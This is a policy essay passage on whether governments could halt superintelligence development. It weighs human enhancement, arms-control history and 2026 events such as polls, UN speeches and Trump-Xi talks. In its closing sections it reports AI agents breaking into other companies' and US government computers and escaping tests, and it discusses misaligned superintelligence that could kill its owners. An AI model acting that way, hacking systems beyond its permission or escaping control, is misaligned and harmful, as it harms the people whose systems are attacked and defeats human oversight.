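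Bostrom also explains how a halt could last too long without anyone intending it. He compares this to a person who plans to swim but refuses to enter cold water. When the date for launching superintelligence arrives, the people in charge may think "not today", and they or their successors may think the same at every later date. Competition would normally end such delays, but a single international body might postpone the launch indefinitely.

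A halt might also end before anyone had met the conditions. Scher and colleagues imagine leaders who suspect that a secret project is close to superintelligence. These leaders would have to weigh the danger of that project against that of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

### Enhanced humans and the need for a second success

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book, Soares and Yudkowsky say they would prefer to use the time from a halt to make humans smarter. They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that people are not intelligent enough to know reliably when they have solved it. Alchemists were sure they were close to making gold, and learned otherwise only when their attempts failed. With superintelligence, one such mistake could kill everyone. People a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice their own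 errors in time. They would also share ordinary human motives, which AI might not.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this plan very uncertain and want people to explore other routes. They also worry that enhanced researchers might try to seize power. They add on another page of the site, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, that smarter people could help even if they never solved alignment. They might design better treaties, or advance medicine so much that there was less reason to hurry toward superintelligence.

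tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, offers a short argument for human intelligence amplification, as its supporters call it. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if their present intelligence were exactly the safest level. So more intelligence probably helps. The argument gives a reason to expect some benefit but says little about how large it is, and smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner if nobody stopped them.

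Enhancement would probably be slow. One proponent of editing adults' genes now thinks their earlier proposal was far too optimistic and expects more from engineering embryos, which might work within a couple of decades. If the technology takes ten years and the resulting children need twenty-five more to become researchers, an agreement would have to last thirty-five years. If it has about a 9 percent chance of collapsing each year, which matches one *AI 2040* author's estimate, it has only about a 4 percent chance of lasting that long. Yudkowsky himself has doubted that there would be time for genetically engineered people.

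A serious objection is that both the halt and whatever follows it, whether enhancement or something else, have to succeed. If each has a 50 percent chance, the whole plan has a 25 percent chance, barely above the 22 percent it needed to beat the mixed plan.

The objection applies to other plans too. Anyone who intends to build superintelligence safely has to solve alignment at some point, and a company in a race has much less time to do it. A failed research programme during a halt would not kill anyone, unlike a failed launch of a superintelligence, and researchers could try again while the halt lasted. They could also pursue several approaches at once, though these might all fail if the problem is too hard for people.

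For these reasons, the probability of the second success depends on the yearly chances of finding a solution and of the agreement collapsing first. Suppose a solution has an invented 5 percent chance of arriving each year. If the agreement has a 9 percent yearly chance of collapsing, the solution comes first a little over a third of the time. If a collapse puts the risk back at 50 percent, the campaign for a halt would need more than a 60 percent chance of success to beat the mixed plan. If the yearly chance of collapse were only 3 percent, the solution would come first more than 60 percent of the time, and the campaign would need about a 36 percent chance of success.

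A halt is worth much more if governments can make it last, or if it still leaves the world safer when it ends early. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Resources for Chapter 13* that the time gained from a halt would be "ultimately finite". That is a good reason to start funding enhancement research before a halt begins, because work started later may not finish before a fragile agreement ends.

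## Whether governments can reach and keep such an agreement

A halt is most valuable if it lasts for decades, so the United States and China would have to agree to one and keep to it. No group of governments has stopped work on a technology as widely useful as AI, and the closest precedents come from arms control. Events in 2026 give some direct evidence of how voters and governments respond to the danger of superintelligence.

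### A ban without the countries that mattered

In January 1946 the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly asked for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons. That June the United States offered to destroy its bombs once an international agency had taken control of atomic energy. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with an immediate ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Both governments said they wanted to eliminate atomic weapons, but they could not agree on who would give up what first. The Soviets rejected limits on producing bomb material because these would have left the Americans with a monopoly, and the Americans refused to disarm without verification.

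A halt on AI could fail in the same way. China might object to stopping while American models are ahead, and the United States might doubt that inspectors could find every Chinese data centre.

Heather Williams, a nuclear policy researcher, goes through this history in *On Theories of Change* (Williams, 2026), which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published in February. She focuses mainly on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which was negotiated in 2017 and entered into force in 2021. More than 70 countries have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons or is an ally that relies on American ones.

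The treaty's supporters planned to get people to think about nuclear weapons in terms of the suffering they cause, then make the weapons illegal, and then rely on growing stigma to pressure the countries that own them. Campaigners had already won bans on landmines and cluster munitions this way. The nuclear powers have a different theory of change, in which countries reduce their arsenals through verified agreements once they feel safer.

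Williams concludes that the campaigners carried out their plan well and got their treaty, but that the treaty has not reduced nuclear weapons. The negotiators left verification mostly unresolved. The campaign also put most of its pressure on democracies. Its main organisation, ICAN, has 86 partner groups in the United States and 57 in France, but only two in China and one in Russia. Even sympathetic governments held back. Sweden had supported the early conferences, but an official inquiry in 2019 warned that joining the treaty would rule out joining NATO. Sweden joined NATO in 2024.

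Williams writes largely from the American government's perspective, and the treaty's supporters always expected stigma to take decades to work. But they would not dispute her account of which countries have joined.

MIRI's draft agreement avoids this mistake by starting with the two countries that matter most and covering verification at length. But this means MIRI cannot get even a symbolic treaty without them. Her criticism applies more to campaigners who collect support wherever they can get it. A superintelligence ban signed by 70 countries that have no leading AI companies might strengthen a norm, but it would not stop any large training runs.

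### Three governments that acted alone

A government that cannot get an agreement can still act first and hope that others follow. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines three times when the United States or the Soviet Union tried this.

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and do only defensive research. The country lost little by this, because his science advisers had found the weapons slow, unreliable and unpredictable, and it had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. Nixon was also under pressure over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The United States began destroying its stocks in 1971 and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility.

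Soviet diplomats had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement they accepted a separate treaty for biological weapons, and countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. As a written agreement, it is the most complete success of the three. But it did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years after signing it.

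In the summer of 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and asked the United States to do the same. He renewed the moratorium several times and kept to it for nineteen months, during which the United States carried out more than twenty tests.

Ronald Reagan thought the moratorium was propaganda. The Soviet Union seemed to have hurried through its own tests beforehand, while the United States was still developing new weapons. American officials also remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had started a similar moratorium in 1958 and abruptly ended it three years later. Gorbachev announced his a day after writing to Reagan, which the Americans took as a sign that he did not expect agreement. The moratorium still helped to revive talks on testing, which led to joint verification experiments in 1988 and the ratification of two older treaties in 1990.

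On 27 September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, take others off its ships and cancel several new missiles, whatever the Soviet Union did. Gorbachev announced similar cuts only eight days later. Bush had telephoned him before his own announcement, and the two already trusted each other. Both countries had mostly finished modernising their arsenals and needed to save money. Bush was also worried about who controlled the Soviet weapons after a failed coup that August. No binding treaty ever covered the cuts to short-range weapons.

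Bidgood and Revill draw only tentative lessons from three cases. They suggest that other countries are more likely to follow a unilateral step when both sides are at a similar stage of development, and when the step requires sacrifice and is hard to reverse. They also advise governments to explain the step privately before announcing it. Even then, the response may take years. In their view, unilateral steps seem to work best once weapons development has levelled off.

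This is discouraging for the AI Futures Project's idea that the United States should pause first to show China that it is serious. The United States could end such a pause at any time, and if the pause began just after American companies had finished a large training run, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect what Reagan suspected in 1985. But the United States has the lead and would be giving up more than Gorbachev was, so its pause might be more convincing than his.

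### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most obvious difference is that AI development has not levelled off. The governments in the successful cases gave up weapons they no longer needed much, and they had others they could use instead. Nixon kept his nuclear and chemical weapons, and Bush had new precision weapons that had just proved effective in the Gulf War. There is no substitute for what a country might hope to get from a superintelligence that obeyed it.

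Nixon and Bush also gave orders about weapons their own armed forces owned. Most advanced AI belongs to companies with investors and customers. A president could not end large training runs with a televised speech, and would probably need Congress to pass a law.

Cheating would also matter more, because a government that secretly built a superintelligence might leave nobody able to retaliate. The secret Soviet programme was dangerous, but the United States could still have retaliated against an attack.

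One difference should make a halt easier. Nuclear weapons help to protect the country that owns them, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owners along with everyone else. A leader who believed this would have no reason to cheat. How far the incentive to cheat depends on that belief can be shown with a little arithmetic. Let q be the chance, in a government's own estimate, that a superintelligence it built in secret would kill everyone. Let G be what it would gain if the project went well and L what it would lose if the project went badly, both compared with keeping to the halt. If nobody could catch it, building would look worthwhile when

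(1 − q) × G > q × L.

If the government considers extinction as bad as winning is good, it would cheat whenever the risk q is below 50 percent. If it considers extinction ten times as bad as that, it would cheat only when q is below about 9 percent. A government that shared Yudkowsky's estimate would keep the agreement in either case, while one that put the risk at 5 percent would be tempted to cheat in both. Fear that the other side is already cheating makes the temptation stronger.

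Inspections and threats therefore matter most for the governments that MIRI has not convinced. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, also thinks the enormous gain from defecting would make any AI treaty unstable. He proposes that governments publicly agree to punish a defector by more than it gained. A future superintelligence could also learn from this agreement what people thought it should do about the defection that created it. This could help only if the superintelligence cared what people thought. MIRI expects that it would not, in which case the defector would not survive to be punished.

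The technical obstacles to an agreement may be smaller than the political ones. Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That would help governments that already wanted an agreement, but it would not create the political will for one.

The record on keeping agreements has also got worse. Williams cites a count of at least nine arms control agreements that Russia has violated or left since 2000. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine ban, which had been a model for the nuclear weapons ban, because they feared Russia. They had supported the landmine ban when they felt safe. An AI halt would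 have to survive similar changes in how safe governments feel, and over a longer period.

Governments have sometimes kept to limits without a treaty in force. Bidgood and Revill note that the United States has kept to the nuclear testing moratorium it began in 1992. But the United States already had nuclear weapons and could keep them under the moratorium.

The United States and China also have much less experience with arms control agreements than the United States and the Soviet Union had. Washington and Beijing have never signed a treaty limiting each other's nuclear arsenals, and China has been expanding its own by about 20 percent a year.

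### One decisive step or many small ones

The history of arms control partly supports both sides of the argument over whether change comes suddenly. Williams finds that progress toward disarmament came in episodes, often after a crisis. She even classifies the nuclear powers' "step-by-step" approach as a theory of sudden change, because it depends on a large improvement in how safe countries feel. The United States has cut its nuclear arsenal by 88 percent since 1991, and most of the world's deepest cuts came with the end of the Cold War rather than through small annual reductions.

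But Bush's sudden initiative followed years of preparation by the two governments. They had negotiated for about a decade before signing the START treaty in July 1991, visited each other's test sites, and carried out an earlier treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Bush's initiative came two months after START and would have been much riskier without it. Gorbachev's failed moratorium had also contributed to this preparation, although it looked like a waste at the time.

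If AI follows the same pattern, a halt could come in one decisive event and still depend on a lot of gradual work beforehand. That would be a reason to draft treaties and practise inspections even while an agreement looks impossible. It would also mean that people pursuing small agreements and those waiting for a large one need each other more than they tend to think.

Governments may not have enough time to reach such an agreement. About five years passed between Gorbachev's moratorium and the ratification of the two testing treaties, even though both had already been signed. The American lead over China in AI is much shorter than that. Arms controllers could also learn from the Cuban Missile Crisis because it ended without nuclear war, whereas people may not survive a first crisis with superintelligence.

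### What Americans want

In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent chose "too fast", with a margin of error of 2.9 points, and 8 percent said it was too slow. Majorities of both parties thought it was too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

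About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Associated Press report on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Competition with China is President Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down, so his position does not seem to reflect what most voters care about. The poll also found that 67 percent disapproved of how he was handling AI.

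Still, a person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting governments to stop it. Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver in Minnesota whose greatest worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. MIRI's halt would do little for him, since it would let companies keep developing self-driving vehicles. Nearly as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control, and politicians could respond to the concern for workers with laws quite different from a halt. About half also said promoting innovation was highly important.

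Voters also have no obvious party to turn to. Labow reports that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. That leaves room for a politician to take up the issue, but also means that neither party has yet had much to lose by ignoring it.

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a seat in the Cabinet, as reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The ban is stricter than MIRI's halt in that it would be permanent, which MIRI's is not meant to be, but it is much weaker in that an American law would not bind China. The bill would also need the signature of a president who opposes slowing down, or enough votes to override his veto. It is good evidence that senators can now respectably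 propose a ban, but not much evidence that Congress will pass one.

### A week at the United Nations

The same month, the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Their call made it harder to dismiss the danger as something only outsiders worry about, but it also gave governments a milder option than the halt MIRI prefers.

The UN General Assembly opened its annual debate about a week later, and Aguirre and his colleagues at FLI summarised what speakers said about AI. On Monday, 21 September, an independent, UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland wanted stronger controls. Trump rejected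 any international scheme to govern AI.

On Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. In FLI's account, no government offered to stop its own companies, although FLI campaigns for strict limits and had reason to emphasise support for them. The 22 countries do not include the two that would have to lead a halt.

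On 29 September, Trump made an agreement with AI companies rather than with other countries. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026), by James Görgen, a critic of the industry, describes the "morally binding" commitment that Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed at a White House lunch. It recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority would receive reports or punish a company that broke the commitment. Chinese officials have as little reason to rely on it as Reagan's officials had to trust a Soviet moratorium that nobody could verify.

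### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington on 25 September and agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Ben Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The dialogue would cover both risks and benefits, and the two leaders also planned a channel for telling each other about AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

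The dialogue's name is probably not the breakthrough it sounds like to people who worry about superintelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two leaders had agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." A dialogue under this name could therefore be entirely about chatbots and trade.

The Washington meeting produced no binding agreement on AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the main safeguard. Xi said AI should remain under human control.

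They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it means. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

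These steps look a little like the beginning of the route in MIRI's appendix, but they lack the parts that would make a halt possible later. Neither government has agreed to track chips with the other or reveal where its data centres are. The incident channel could still help, since officials who have handled a few emergencies together may find it easier to negotiate a more demanding agreement.

Official Chinese publications now describe the risks of AI in more alarming terms. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest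 language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

Yudkowsky and Soares could have written parts of that warning, and the journal probably would not have printed it if the leadership objected to the subject. That makes it harder to argue that China would never consider a halt. But the essay does not commit China to limits on training or to foreign inspectors, and a government can warn about a dangerous technology and keep building it, as the nuclear powers have done for eighty years.

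By the autumn of 2026, Xi, the 22 countries at the UN, about eight in ten Americans and the heads of OpenAI all agreed that AI should stay under human control. This position is popular partly because it does not require anyone to stop. Someone who thinks companies can control a superintelligence can accept it and keep racing to build one. A government that agreed to a halt would have to give up specific training runs on a specific date and let a rival verify that it had done so. No government with a leading AI company has publicly offered that.

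There is no good way to turn all this into a probability. Some *AI 2040* authors gave their own, more permissive deal a 3 to 15 percent chance, and those estimates don't look unreasonable after these events. The growing alarm, especially in China, justifies a somewhat higher estimate, but Trump's open refusal is a reason to keep it low while he is in office. A halt would require more from both governments than that deal would, so its chances are probably lower in the next few years.

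### Persuasion or incidents

MIRI's strategy depends on persuading policymakers that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Concern rose sharply in the year after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, but AI agents also began breaking into other people's computers that year, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the book.

The timing suggests that the incidents influenced politics more than the book did. Two months after the book came out, MIRI's researchers still saw no political will for a halt. Most of the political events described here, including the UN panel's warning and Amodei's call for pacing, came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 26 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Görgen writes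 that the company had not noticed at the time.

The AP-NORC poll cannot settle the question, because its interviews ran from 24 to 28 September, in the middle of this news and just after the speeches at the UN. Some of the 64 percent may have been reacting to that week's headlines, and a single poll cannot show how many already thought in June that AI was moving too fast.

Persuasion probably did more than the timing suggests. Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and *Qiushi* wrote about an intelligence explosion, ideas that researchers and campaigners had spent years arguing for before the summer. A break-in at a software company does not by itself make people think of extinction, and it could just as well have led to a debate about computer security. The incidents seem to have made officials listen, and officials seem to have drawn on the older arguments to judge what the incidents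 might mean. It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to MIRI in particular.

People have had a similar disagreement since the 1980s about whether protest helped remove American cruise missiles from England. Women set up a protest camp at Greenham Common in 1981 to keep the missiles out. The missiles arrived in 1983 and left between 1989 and 1991, under a treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev. Many of the protesters believe they helped bring about the treaty, and cite supporting remarks by Gorbachev. Williams finds that most empirical research attributes the treaty to better relations between the two governments, though she allows that protest may also have mattered.

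If people change their minds mainly because of incidents, campaigners depend on events they cannot control. MIRI's 2024 strategy allowed for a disaster having this effect, but Miotti does not want to wait for one. His reluctance is reasonable, because the next incident could be much worse than a break-in, and one bad enough to persuade everyone might come too late to help.

Officials also tend to fix the problem they have just seen. After the summer's break-ins, the companies asked for better disclosure of incidents, the United States and China planned a channel for reporting them, and the White House got a promise of internal controls. These are sensible responses to agents that escape from a test, but none of them would stop a company from training a more capable model. To get a halt, someone still has to persuade governments that the next model could be far more dangerous than the last.
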